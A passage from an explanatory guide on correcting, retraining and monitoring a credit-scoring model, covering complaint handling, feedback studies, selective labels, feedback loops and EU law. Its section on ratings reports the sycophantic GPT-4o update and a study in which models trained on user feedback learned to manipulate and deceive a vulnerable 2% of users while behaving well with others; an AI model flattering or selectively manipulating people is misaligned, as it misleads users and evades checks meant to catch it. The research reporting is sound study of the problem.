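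Wrong labels are the hardest to find because they usually concern other people's loans. The three in the table were found only because the same false default appeared in the borrowers' own files.

### Why the matching comes before retraining

Of the 40 cases, 26 are of almost no use for retraining. In each, the existing formula approves the applicant once the lender corrects her record, and there is no repayment outcome to train on.

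The developer could do real damage by adding the 26 files uncorrected and labelling them "repaid". If the other weights stayed the same, the weight for a missed payment would have to fall from 0.8 to about 0.11 for the formula to approve the applicant despite the false record. The lender would then approve everyone with her income and debts who really had missed a payment, and about a third of them would default. It would still refuse someone whose file wrongly included two of a stranger's missed payments.

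Repairing the matching also helps people who never complained. Suppose the lender searches the quarter's files for mismatched dates of birth and finds 90 people it refused only because of somebody else's missed payment. Of these, 26 complained. The lender can write to the other 64, and next quarter's applicants won't have the problem.

The training data also included the supplier's records, so the developer should correct those records and then refit the formula. This retraining is worth doing because it uses thousands of corrected records instead of 40 complaints.

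### What to record

All of this depends on records the lender kept before anyone complained. For each decision, it needs the model version, the input values at the time and their sources, the score, the threshold, and the explanation it sent. For each review, it needs the evidence, the corrected values, the outcome, the cause of any error, and any repair that followed.

The original inputs are easy to lose, because a clerk who corrects the missed payment by typing over it also deletes the evidence that the matching failed. Keeping the explanations people received can help reveal errors that nobody has reported. If nearly all the name-matching complaints come from people whose letter mentioned a missed payment, there are probably others who don't know they are affected by the same error because their letters didn't mention one. Reviewers should also log rejected complaints, because the share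 that succeeded can't be calculated without them.

The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends this connection between appeals and evaluation. Under Measure 3.3, organisations should set up ways for end users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, and build these into the metrics they use to evaluate the system. Govern 5.2 recommends a mechanism that regularly brings "adjudicated feedback", meaning feedback somebody has assessed, into design and implementation. Manage 4.1 includes appeal and override in the plan for monitoring a system after deployment.

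The framework doesn't specify how many upheld complaints should lead to a repair or who must make it. A lender could follow the wording of Measure 3.3 by putting a count of appeals on a dashboard. The count would be much more useful broken down by cause and supplier, because a manager would know what to do next if 26 of 40 appeals were traced to one supplier.

Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is still current, though NIST says it is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The plan did not call for removing the provisions on feedback and appeals.

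### Reasons without a way to reply

A lender that explains its refusals also has to decide whether applicants can respond to them. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when people see a model's reasons but can't correct them. They ran two experiments, each with 180 online participants, who imagined they were sorting their boss's email with help from a model that labelled each message as hockey or baseball. In the first experiment, the researchers trained the model on 16 emails, and it was right 76.5% of the time. In the second, they trained it on 200 emails, and it was right 94.4% of the time.

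Each participant reviewed 20 emails. Half the participants saw an explanation, which highlighted the three words that most influenced the prediction. A third of participants could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected each label, and a third named three words that the model should use. They then rated their frustration, their trust and their willingness to use the model on seven-point scales, and said whether they expected it to improve. The researchers kept the model fixed so that the ratings wouldn't depend on how well it learned from the feedback. They told participants that their feedback would be incorporated afterwards.

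The table gives the share who agreed that the weaker model would frustrate them, with about 30 people in each cell.

| | No feedback | Correct the label | Name the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

Explanations raised frustration and lowered trust, while the chance to give feedback lowered frustration and raised trust. The two effects were additive, so the statistics didn't support the researchers' suspicion that explanations would be especially irritating when people couldn't give feedback. Participants' comments suggest that the highlighted words annoyed them mainly because they showed how bad the model was.

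Frustration was lower with the better model, and neither explanations nor feedback clearly changed it. But participants trusted the model less when they had to name words without seeing the model's own words than when they had neither explanations nor feedback. In both experiments, participants rated the ability to give feedback as very important (6.4 and 6.3 out of 7), whichever version they had used.

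A lender should probably worry most about the finding that 53% of participants who could give the weaker model no feedback still thought it would now correctly label an email it had got wrong. Some believed that such systems get better with use. A refused applicant might likewise assume that her complaint has fixed the model, when the lender has only changed her result. In its design guidance on user feedback, Microsoft advises telling people that their feedback arrived, how the company will use it and whether anything changes immediately.

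Afterwards, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback to the models. Corrected labels raised the weaker model's accuracy to 83.6% on average, and suggested words raised it to 86.2%. The better model gained much less, reaching 95.1% with corrected labels and 95.8% with suggested words. Feedback from people who had seen explanations was no more useful than feedback from people who hadn't.

These results come from a simple task with nothing at stake, in which participants played operators rather than people a model had refused. The experiments are decent evidence of how explanations and feedback combine, but not of how angry a refused applicant will be.

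### Correcting a model's reasons

Only one of the lender's 40 complaints pointed to a problem with the model. The model has four constants, so a developer can look at the formula and refit it. Larger models are harder to correct, and a label shows only that the answer was wrong. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods for training or debugging a model using people's responses to its explanations.

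These methods are most useful when a model gives right answers for bad reasons. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, recall a hospital model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. The pattern was real because patients with asthma had received better care, but using the model to decide who needed care would have put them in danger.

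#### Explanatory debugging

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built an email sorter whose explanation doubles as its control panel. It shows the words that count towards each folder as bars, and the user can drag a bar up or down, or add and delete words. The classifier estimates how likely word w is in folder c as

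Pr(w | c) = (p_wc + F_wc) / (Σ p + Σ F)

F_wc is how often the word occurs in that folder's training messages, and p_wc is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, usually 1. The sums run over all words. The user changes p_wc by dragging a bar. Suppose "goalie" occurs 3 times among 400 words of hockey messages, and the classifier's vocabulary has 100 words. The probability of "goalie" is then 4/500, or 0.8%. If the user raises its p_wc from 1 to 9, the probability rises to 12/508, about 2.4%.

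The researchers gave 77 people with little or no programming experience half an hour to improve a classifier initially trained on ten labelled messages. Participants who could see and edit the words it used labelled 47 messages on average, while those who could only label messages averaged 182. The editors' classifiers still performed better, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.85 against 0.77. The editors also scored 52% higher on a test of how the system worked.

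The result reversed when the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages instead of a short list. The classifiers from people who had only labelled messages scored 0.94, against 0.87 for those from the editors. Many labels can therefore improve a model more than good reasons can, if labels are easy to collect. A lender with 40 upheld complaints a quarter has few labels, so it should get as much as it can from each complaint.

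The experiment can't separate the effect of seeing explanations from that of editing words, because the editors did both. Smith-Renner and colleagues later found that explanations did not improve the quality of feedback, which suggests that the editing mattered more.

The paper recommends always honouring the user's feedback. That suits someone sorting her own email, since she decides what belongs where. It would work badly for a loan model, because applicants would set the weight on missed payments to zero. At a lender, an analyst should make such edits after checking the applicant's complaint. The paper's principle that users must be able to undo any change applies equally well to lending.

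#### A penalty for the wrong reason

Ross and colleagues put the correction into training itself. A person marks the inputs that shouldn't matter, and the developer trains the network to minimise

− Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d [ A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk ]² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network assigns to that class. In the second term, A_nd is 1 if somebody has marked feature d as irrelevant for example n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how strongly the network's output responds to that feature, so this term grows when the output depends on features marked irrelevant. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small.

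To test this, the researchers added a grey square to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network achieves on digits without squares.

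In a simpler experiment, marking just 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to change which rule the network used, as long as every training batch included some of them. If the weight λ₁ is far too high, however, the network ignores the right answers and does no better than guessing. Developers normally choose such settings by checking accuracy on data held back from training, but that check is unreliable when the held-back data contain the same misleading clue.

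*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) describes a different way to train on the reasons people give, and reports that it gets better results than this kind of penalty on three datasets with misleading features.

#### Counterexamples

The penalty requires a model whose derivatives the developer can calculate. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposes CAIPI, a method that works with any model because it changes only the training data.

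1. The program picks a case, usually one the model is unsure about, and shows a person the prediction and a LIME explanation.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right answer. If it is right but the explanation relies on something irrelevant, the person marks that part.
3. For each marked part, the program makes several copies of the case in which that part is different and the answer is the same.
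4. It adds the case and the copies to the training data, refits the model and starts again.

If a loan model relied on the month of application, an analyst would mark the month as irrelevant, and the program would add copies of the file to the training data with different months but the same outcome.

Teso and Kersting tried the copying step on pictures of clothing with misleading squares like those in the digit experiment. Accuracy rose from 48% to 82% with one altered copy of each training image, and passed the gradient penalty's 85% with more copies. But the program had the exact position of every square and corrected every image. A team of analysts would not correct every image by hand, and some of the corrections they did make would be wrong.

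The model must also be able to represent the corrected rule. In another test, counterexamples had little effect on one type of classifier because it was poorly suited to rules that use only a few features.

### Correcting one step of the calculation

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can name, then uses only those concepts to make its final prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one for knee x-rays that predicts ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and uses them to predict the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that a "bone spur" is only a flaw in the image, they can change that value, and the model recalculates the severity.

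The lender's formula could serve as the second half of such a model. If a network extracted income, debt payments and missed payments from bank statements, the applicant could correct the missed payments to zero and get a new score immediately.

On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the x-ray models had a typical error of about 0.42, slightly better than the 0.44 of an ordinary network. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the x-ray models' error to about 0.3. For identifying bird species from photographs, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the ordinary one 17.5%, so the readable step can reduce accuracy somewhat. Koh and colleagues took the corrections from the datasets' own annotations, which makes the gains optimistic, because a real radiologist sometimes makes mistakes.

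Correcting a model with true facts can make it less accurate. When the researchers trained one x-ray model to put far more weight on the final grade than on the findings, its values for findings such as "bone spur" no longer matched what those words mean. Replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

In research from 2026, correcting concepts made some models more accurate and others less accurate. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a training method that limits how much extra information the concept values carry. With this method, accuracy rose steadily with each group of concepts corrected. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested several designs on pictures of invented robots. Most became more accurate after corrections when the concepts were well chosen, but some became less accurate when software had chosen the concepts. In one case, error-free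 corrections to at most one concept per robot lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 66.2%. The tests also showed that, in one design, correcting a concept the network had never learned to recognise changed almost nothing, because the network's internal values for "present" and "absent" were nearly the same.

Even a successful correction of this kind fixes only one decision. The network that misread the applicant's statement will make the same mistake with the next one unless someone collects the corrections and retrains it.

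### Repairs inside a language model

Developers with access to a language model's activations can also remove the part of the computation that uses the wrong reason. Karvonen and Marks did this by neutralising the activation patterns for race and gender in models that screened résumés.

An earlier experiment shows how people can choose which features to remove from a model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier mostly learned gender and was right only about 62% of the time on balanced data. The researchers inspected the internal features it used and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. Accuracy rose to about 88% without any new labels.

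Casademunt and colleagues (2025) applied the idea during training with a method called concept ablation fine-tuning, which switches off unwanted concepts while the model learns a new task. Training a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In one test, the method cut such answers roughly tenfold.

These results are promising for faults that somebody can name and find, but they do nothing for a false record.

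### How much corrections help

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) measures a repair by the share of errors it removes:

Gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error before

This makes it easier to compare a weak model with a strong one. Applied to the experiments above, it gives the following.

| Experiment | Who corrected | Accuracy before and after | Errors removed |
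|---|---|---|---|
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, weaker model | People naming words | 76.5% → 86.2% | 41% |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, better model | People naming words | 94.4% → 95.8% | 25% |
| Teso and Kersting, clothing | Program with perfect knowledge | 48% → 82% | 65% |
| Ross and colleagues, digits | Marks placed exactly on the squares | 55% → about 96% | about 91% |

The largest gains came from perfect corrections of a flaw that the researchers had planted. Real people removed a smaller share of the errors, even on an easy task. A lender should expect gains closer to those in the first two rows, and possibly smaller.

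Many of these methods also add training data, which may explain some of the improvement regardless of what people's feedback said. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) controls for this by including a "teacher" that accepts or rejects each proposed counterexample at random. If a model trained with the random teacher improves as much as one trained with the expert, the expert's judgement added nothing. A lender could run the same comparison before paying analysts to mark up explanations.

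User corrections can also make a system less accurate. Smith-Renner and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this happened, and Kulesza and colleagues included an undo button for that reason. A person sees one case at a time, and a word or fact that looks irrelevant in that case may be useful in many others.

Penalising a model for using one bad reason may lead it to use another. Ross and colleagues showed this with small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules. When they penalised the pixels for the first rule, the network switched to the second. Both rules were valid in that experiment, but a lender's model may switch to a rule that isn't. If a network that reads bank statements has been judging applicants by their bank's logo, and the developer penalises the logo, it may start using the bank's typeface. The explanation would no longer mention the logo,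 but the lender would still refuse the same customers.

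## When feedback misleads

Upheld complaints and corrected labels can mislead the people who rely on them even when every one is accurate. The few applicants who complain may differ from the rest. A lender sees repayment only from people it lent to, and its decisions can change the outcomes it later trains on. Ratings can also mislead, because people tend to reward answers they like. Collecting more of the same feedback doesn't fix these problems.

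### Complaints come from a small and unusual group

Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them appeal, and 20 win. Even if the reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the results don't show how many of the other 950 refusals were wrong. The total number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 20, if all 950 were right, to 970, if none were. The share of wrong refusals therefore lies between 2% and 97%. The lender can't conclude that it is 40% because 20 of 50 appeals succeeded, or 2% because 20 of 1,000 refusals were overturned.

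The extremes of the range are implausible, but appeals alone can't narrow it, just as they couldn't for the health insurers. Of the 90 people refused because of the name-matching fault, only 26 complained. Other faults are harder for applicants to see, so the complaint log overrepresents the visible ones.

The remedy is to review some refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose the lender picks 100 of the 950 at random, and reviewers check each one against primary evidence as if the applicant had complained. They find 5 wrong. The estimated share of wrong refusals is then

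(20 + 0.05 × 950) / 1,000 = 6.75%

The 95% confidence interval for 5 in 100 runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, which puts the overall share between about 3.6% and 12.7%. Reviewing 100 files has narrowed the range from 95 percentage points to about nine. Reviewing 400 files and finding 20 wrong would narrow it further, to roughly 5% to 9%.

These figures assume that the reviewers catch every error. If they miss half of the wrong refusals in the sample, the true share is closer to 11.5%, so the lender should plant known errors here too. It should also compare the causes found in the random sample with those in the complaint log. If three of the five wrong refusals come from a cause that complainants rarely mention, the log is a poor guide to what needs repair. Another warning sign is a group of applicants whom the lender often refuses but who seldom appeal.

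### Outcomes the lender never sees

A reviewer can establish that a record was false, but not whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this gap in bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases him, so nobody can directly check an algorithm's predictions about the people the judge jailed.

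The missing outcomes can outnumber the known ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives 2012 figures for LendingClub, an American online lender. Of 53,367 loans with a final outcome, 8,644 (16%) ended in default. LendingClub refused another 337,277 applications. If it had lent to everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 89%. The two groups' records also aren't fully comparable, because LendingClub recorded credit scores and loan amounts differently for accepted and refused applicants.

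Testing a model only on approved loans makes it look better than it is, because those loans exclude the riskiest applicants. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could measure this effect because they had data on loans that a lender had approved at random. Estimates from ordinary approved loans typically missed the true default rate by 3.6 percentage points. The gap was far larger in a simulation where the researchers knew every outcome, with an estimated default rate of 1.4% and an actual rate of 21%.

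They got better estimates by treating the missing outcomes as uncertain. Their program gives each refused applicant a presumed probability of default, for example from the model already in use, and draws an outcome for each at random. It tests the new model on accepted and refused applicants together, then repeats both steps many times and averages the results. This reduced the typical error to 1.3 points. In the simulations, it beat testing on approved loans alone, even when the presumed probabilities were badly wrong.

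Guessing the missing outcomes to train a better model helped less. Only four of the nine methods the researchers compared ranked above ignoring refused applicants. Their own method did best, lowering the default rate among the applicants a model would approve from 23.9% to 22.1%. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter raised the rate to 31.4%.

The lender in the running example may not need such methods for training. If it approves or rejects applicants by its formula alone, it knows exactly why each outcome is missing, and Kozodoi and colleagues note that logistic regression then needs no correction. Skipping the correction still assumes that the formula's shape holds below the threshold, where the lender has no outcomes to check it against. That assumption is weaker if loan officers overrule the formula for reasons they don't record.

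The lender could also ask a credit agency how refused applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere. This is cheap, but it covers only people whom other lenders accepted, perhaps on different terms. For the applicant whose file included a stranger's missed payment, the agency might even report the stranger's repayments.

When several people make the decisions, differences in their strictness can help to test a model. Suppose applications go to loan officers at random, and a lenient officer approves 80 in 100 while a strict one approves 60. To test the model at the strict officer's approval rate, the lender takes the lenient officer's 80 loans, removes the 20 that the model considers riskiest and counts the defaults among the other 60. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this approach for judges. The approach doesn't work when one formula with one threshold decides every case. *Advancing evaluation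 of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer methods that researchers have demonstrated in criminal justice.

#### Approving a few applicants at random

The most direct remedy is to lend to some of the people the model would refuse. Suppose the lender earns 300 euros on a loan that is repaid and loses 1,200 on a default, so it breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. It approves 100 refused applicants at random, and 60 repay. It earns 18,000 euros on those loans and loses 48,000 on the other 40, a net loss of 30,000 euros. In return, it learns that between about 50% and 70% of the people it refuses would repay. If it approved one in twenty refused applicants, each of these loans should count twenty times when the developer trains or tests the next model, because it represents twenty refused applicants.

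*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes controlling the cost by limiting how far below the threshold the lender explores and how often. If the lender explores only between 0.70 and 0.80, and 75 of the 100 borrowers repay, it loses 7,500 euros instead of 30,000. But it learns nothing about people who score below 0.70, including the applicant, who scored 0.67. The paper also shows, in its model, that a lender that never explores can end up with thresholds that are too high and so select too few people from minority groups.

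Exploration harms some borrowers as well as the lender. In the first version, 40 people default on loans they would not otherwise have received, and their credit records suffer. Smaller loans would limit the harm, though people who repay 300 euros may not repay 30,000. Exploration is easier to defend in recruitment, the subject of *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), because an unsuccessful interview harms a candidate much less than a default harms a borrower.

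### Decisions that change the data

#### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers then record the crimes they come across, and those records go back into the software. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed how this feedback loop can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

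Suppose two areas have equal crime, and a patrol in either has a one in ten chance of finding an incident. By chance, past records show 60 incidents in area A and 40 in area B. The police send out 100 patrols a month. The table shows the average counts after a year for three ways of using the records.

| Use of the records | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide patrols in proportion to records | 132 | 88 | 60% |
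| Send every patrol to the area with more records | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| Divide patrols in proportion, but discard some of the finds | 89 | 69 | 56% |

In the first row, 60 patrols find 6 incidents in A each month and 40 patrols find 4 in B. The new records repeat the old split, so the accidental imbalance at the start persists. A manager could still notice the fault by dividing incidents by patrols, which gives one incident per ten patrols in both areas.

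The last row shows the remedy that Ensign and colleagues propose. If 60% of patrols go to A, the police discard 60% of the incidents that patrols find there and 40% of those they find in B. Both areas then add 2.4 incidents to the records in the first month, and the split moves slowly towards half and half. The police could instead keep every incident and give it less weight the more patrols its area gets. This has the same effect on average and is the same correction as counting a random approval twenty times.

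When crime rates differ, the loop can exaggerate the difference. Ensign and colleagues proved that if one area has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, and police assign patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the second area eventually gets every patrol, although its fair share is 52%. This may take a very long time. If the areas start with equal records, the total number of records would have to grow about 70-fold, on average, before the second area got even 60% of patrols.

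Patrols concentrate in one area faster when the difference in crime rates is larger. The researchers simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with crime rates based on estimates of drug use. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days it came to receive all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it. Discarding some of the crimes that patrols found brought the split close to the correct one. This filtering also helped when the researchers applied it to the data going into PredPol, a commercial program, without changing the program.

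These results all come from simulations that assumed patrols and residents record crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues warn that the remedy might fail if they don't. The same loop can arise outside policing. A lender that sends its fraud investigators wherever they found fraud before should likewise look at how many cases they find per investigation rather than in total.

#### Stable and optimal models

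Extra patrols change which crimes the police record. A high interest rate goes further, since it can help cause the default that the lender predicted. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they predict. The researchers write D(θ) for the population of people and outcomes that results from using a model with constants θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on the population it has itself brought about:

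PR(θ) = average of loss(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is one person's features and outcome. This leads to two notions of a good model:

- A performatively optimal model has the lowest PR(θ) of all models.
- A performatively stable model has the lowest error on the population that it brings about, compared with other models judged on that same population. Retraining it would return the same model.

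Their example is a biased coin, but the formulas also fit an artificial loan market. Half of the borrowers look risky and half look safe. Without the model's influence, 70% of the risky-looking group and 30% of the safe-looking group would default. The lender sets interest rates based on the model's predicted default rate. Each percentage point that the prediction is above or below 50% raises or lowers the actual default rate by 0.2 points.

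A model trained before the lender used it predicts a 70% default rate for the risky half of borrowers. Using the model raises their actual default rate to 74%. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, which raises the actual rate to 74.8%, and with further retraining both settle at 75%.

| Model | Predicted default, risky half | Actual default, risky half | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
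| Trained before use | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model would pass a calibration check, although the lender's own prices cause 5 of the 75 defaults among every 100 risky borrowers. The optimal model exaggerates but has the lowest error because more extreme outcomes are easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction, and risky borrowers default most often under this model.

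Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and small changes to the model have small enough effects on the population. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that the two models can also be far apart, and develop methods to search for the optimal model directly.

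A lender could test for this kind of loop by charging a random group of borrowers the standard interest rate, whatever the model predicts, and comparing their defaults with those of similar borrowers whose rate was based on the prediction. This costs some revenue, but it measures how much harm the pricing does. Checking calibration doesn't reliably reveal the loop. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) is about detecting such effects in streaming data.

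#### Hospital models that prevent what they predict

In a hospital, a prediction can prevent the outcome it predicts. If staff act on a model's warning and save a patient, her record shows a survivor with all the signs of danger. A model retrained on such records may make the same mistake as the model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this with 130,000 intensive care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors acted on a prediction and how well the treatment worked. In the first two scenarios below, they set the model to flag 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it left unflagged.

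| Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| The hospital retrains a mortality model once after using it | 9% to 39% in specificity |
| It builds a mortality model after introducing a model for kidney injury | 8% to 15% in specificity |
| It uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The second result is the most awkward for a hospital, because even a carefully built new model can be affected by another developer's model. Vaid and colleagues found no way of updating models that worked in every setting, and concluded that hospitals may have to record when they use a model. At a minimum, hospitals would need to note whether staff saw the prediction and what they did about it. A lender that offers payment holidays to borrowers a model flags needs the same records.

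The size of the losses is uncertain because real hospitals seldom know in advance how often staff will follow a model or how much good it will do. The study also covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of data. Retraining can work well when the data change for other reasons. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining every six months raised a model's average AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients, from 0.875 to 0.893. That model ran only in simulation, so its predictions could not have changed what happened to the patients.

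### Ratings reward what pleases

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the language models in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. In the training it describes, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together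 they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

That was an early assessment. Neither account describes an experiment in which the company removed only the ratings signal, so it isn't clear how much of the problem that signal caused.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but that trial used thumbs-up ratings as one of its measures, so it rewarded the same thing as the new training signal. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers, and later said this was the wrong call.

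OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, however, quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that "including thumbs up data at all is risky".

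#### Newer research on user ratings

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A check on average behaviour could easily miss this, so testers need to check separately how models treat the users most likely to be susceptible.

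That kind of targeting requires the model to recognise susceptible users. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) examines training in which the model can't identify which users want validation. In theory, the model then optimises for an average of all users, so people who wanted a frank answer may get a flattering one too.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes more ordinary problems with a chatbot already in use. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, so a model that predicted ratings scored long answers higher than questions. Users also tended to rate answers at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the model favoured flattery. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training directly on predicted ratings and now use them as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

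Ranking is safer only if developers limit it. Suppose each candidate answer has a 10% chance of being flattering, and flattering answers always score highest. Choosing the highest-scoring of two answers produces flattery 19% of the time, and choosing the highest-scoring of ten produces it 65% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this effect mathematically, both for choosing among answers and for training on a learned reward.

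Ratings still contain useful information. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that Han and colleagues (2025) trained a system to predict users' positive reactions and improved results in live use, though they had to balance this against helpfulness and safety. Researchers also disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on human preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that a common test, which counts how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees, confuses how strongly the user's opinion moves the model with how firmly the model held its initial answer. Later training mainly changes how firmly the model holds that initial answer.

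A better test for flattery is to describe the same quarrel to the model twice, once from each side. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts a model as sycophantic if it tells both parties they were in the right. On a similar measure, *Locating Sycophancy* cites a finding that models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts.

The lender would have this problem if it asked refused applicants to rate their letters and used the ratings to improve later ones. Applicants might well rate a warm letter that blames "current lending conditions" above one that states the missed payment, but only the second would help them find an error. If ratings rise while fewer letters pass the fidelity tests, the lender is learning to please people. It should judge letters by whether they match the model and whether readers can spot an error planted in the file, and it should investigate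 cases with low ratings.

### What EU law requires of systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers some of these loops, specifically those in high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Developers must build these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

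Credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list, but it is debatable whether the article covers the lender. The lender's formula stays fixed until the developer refits it. If the developer refits it every year on the lender's own loans, past refusals determine which outcomes go into the new formula, and this is the kind of loop the article describes. The developer could argue that a formula fixed between refits does not "continue to learn". A cautious developer would assume the duty applies, because the fault is the same whether the model learns nightly or yearly.

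The article probably would not have applied to the GPT-4o update, since a general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it learns from ratings. It also doesn't cover an unrepresentative complaint log, because that bias comes from who complains, not from the system's outputs. The article doesn't define "appropriate" mitigation, so a developer has to decide how many random approvals to recommend, or how heavily to weight them, and be ready to justify the choice.

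## When to reassess and what to measure

Even a fixed lending formula can get worse over time. Its developer tested it on past loans, and the test results hold only while the applicants, the economy and the lender's use of the formula stay roughly the same. The lender reassesses the formula to find out when these have changed, and has to decide what to measure, how often, and how large a change should prompt action.

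### Four ways a model stops working

The inputs can change, which researchers call covariate shift. Suppose the lender starts advertising to students, who earn less than most of its past borrowers. If the formula describes students as well as it described everyone else, the lender will refuse more people but its predictions will still be right. The predictions will be wrong if students on low incomes repay differently from the low earners in the training data.

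The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, which is called concept drift. Suppose prices rise, and households with the same income and debts have less to spare, though their applications look no different. If the true constant in the lender's formula falls from 1.0 to 0.7, every borrower's odds of repaying fall by 26%. Borrowers whom the formula gives a 10% risk of default now default 13% of the time, and those at the threshold default 25% of the time instead of 20%.

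The other two causes are changes that people make. One is a change in how the lender uses the model. It might use a score developed for small loans to approve large ones, or its loan officers might stop checking payslips because the model has usually been right. The other is a new version of the model from the supplier.

| What changed | What shows it | How soon | What to do before outcomes are known |
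|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The share of applicants in each band of income, debts and missed payments | Days or weeks | Check a sample of records against their source |
| Relation to outcomes | The gap between predicted and actual defaults | Months or years | Watch for late instalments, and lend more cautiously near the threshold |
| Use | A log of which decisions use the score, and how often staff overrule it | At once, if staff keep the log | Suspend the new use until somebody has tested it |
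| Version | Differences between the old and new scores for the same files | Before release | Run both versions, and decide by the old one |

### Before the outcomes arrive

Lenders often measure changes in inputs with the population stability index:

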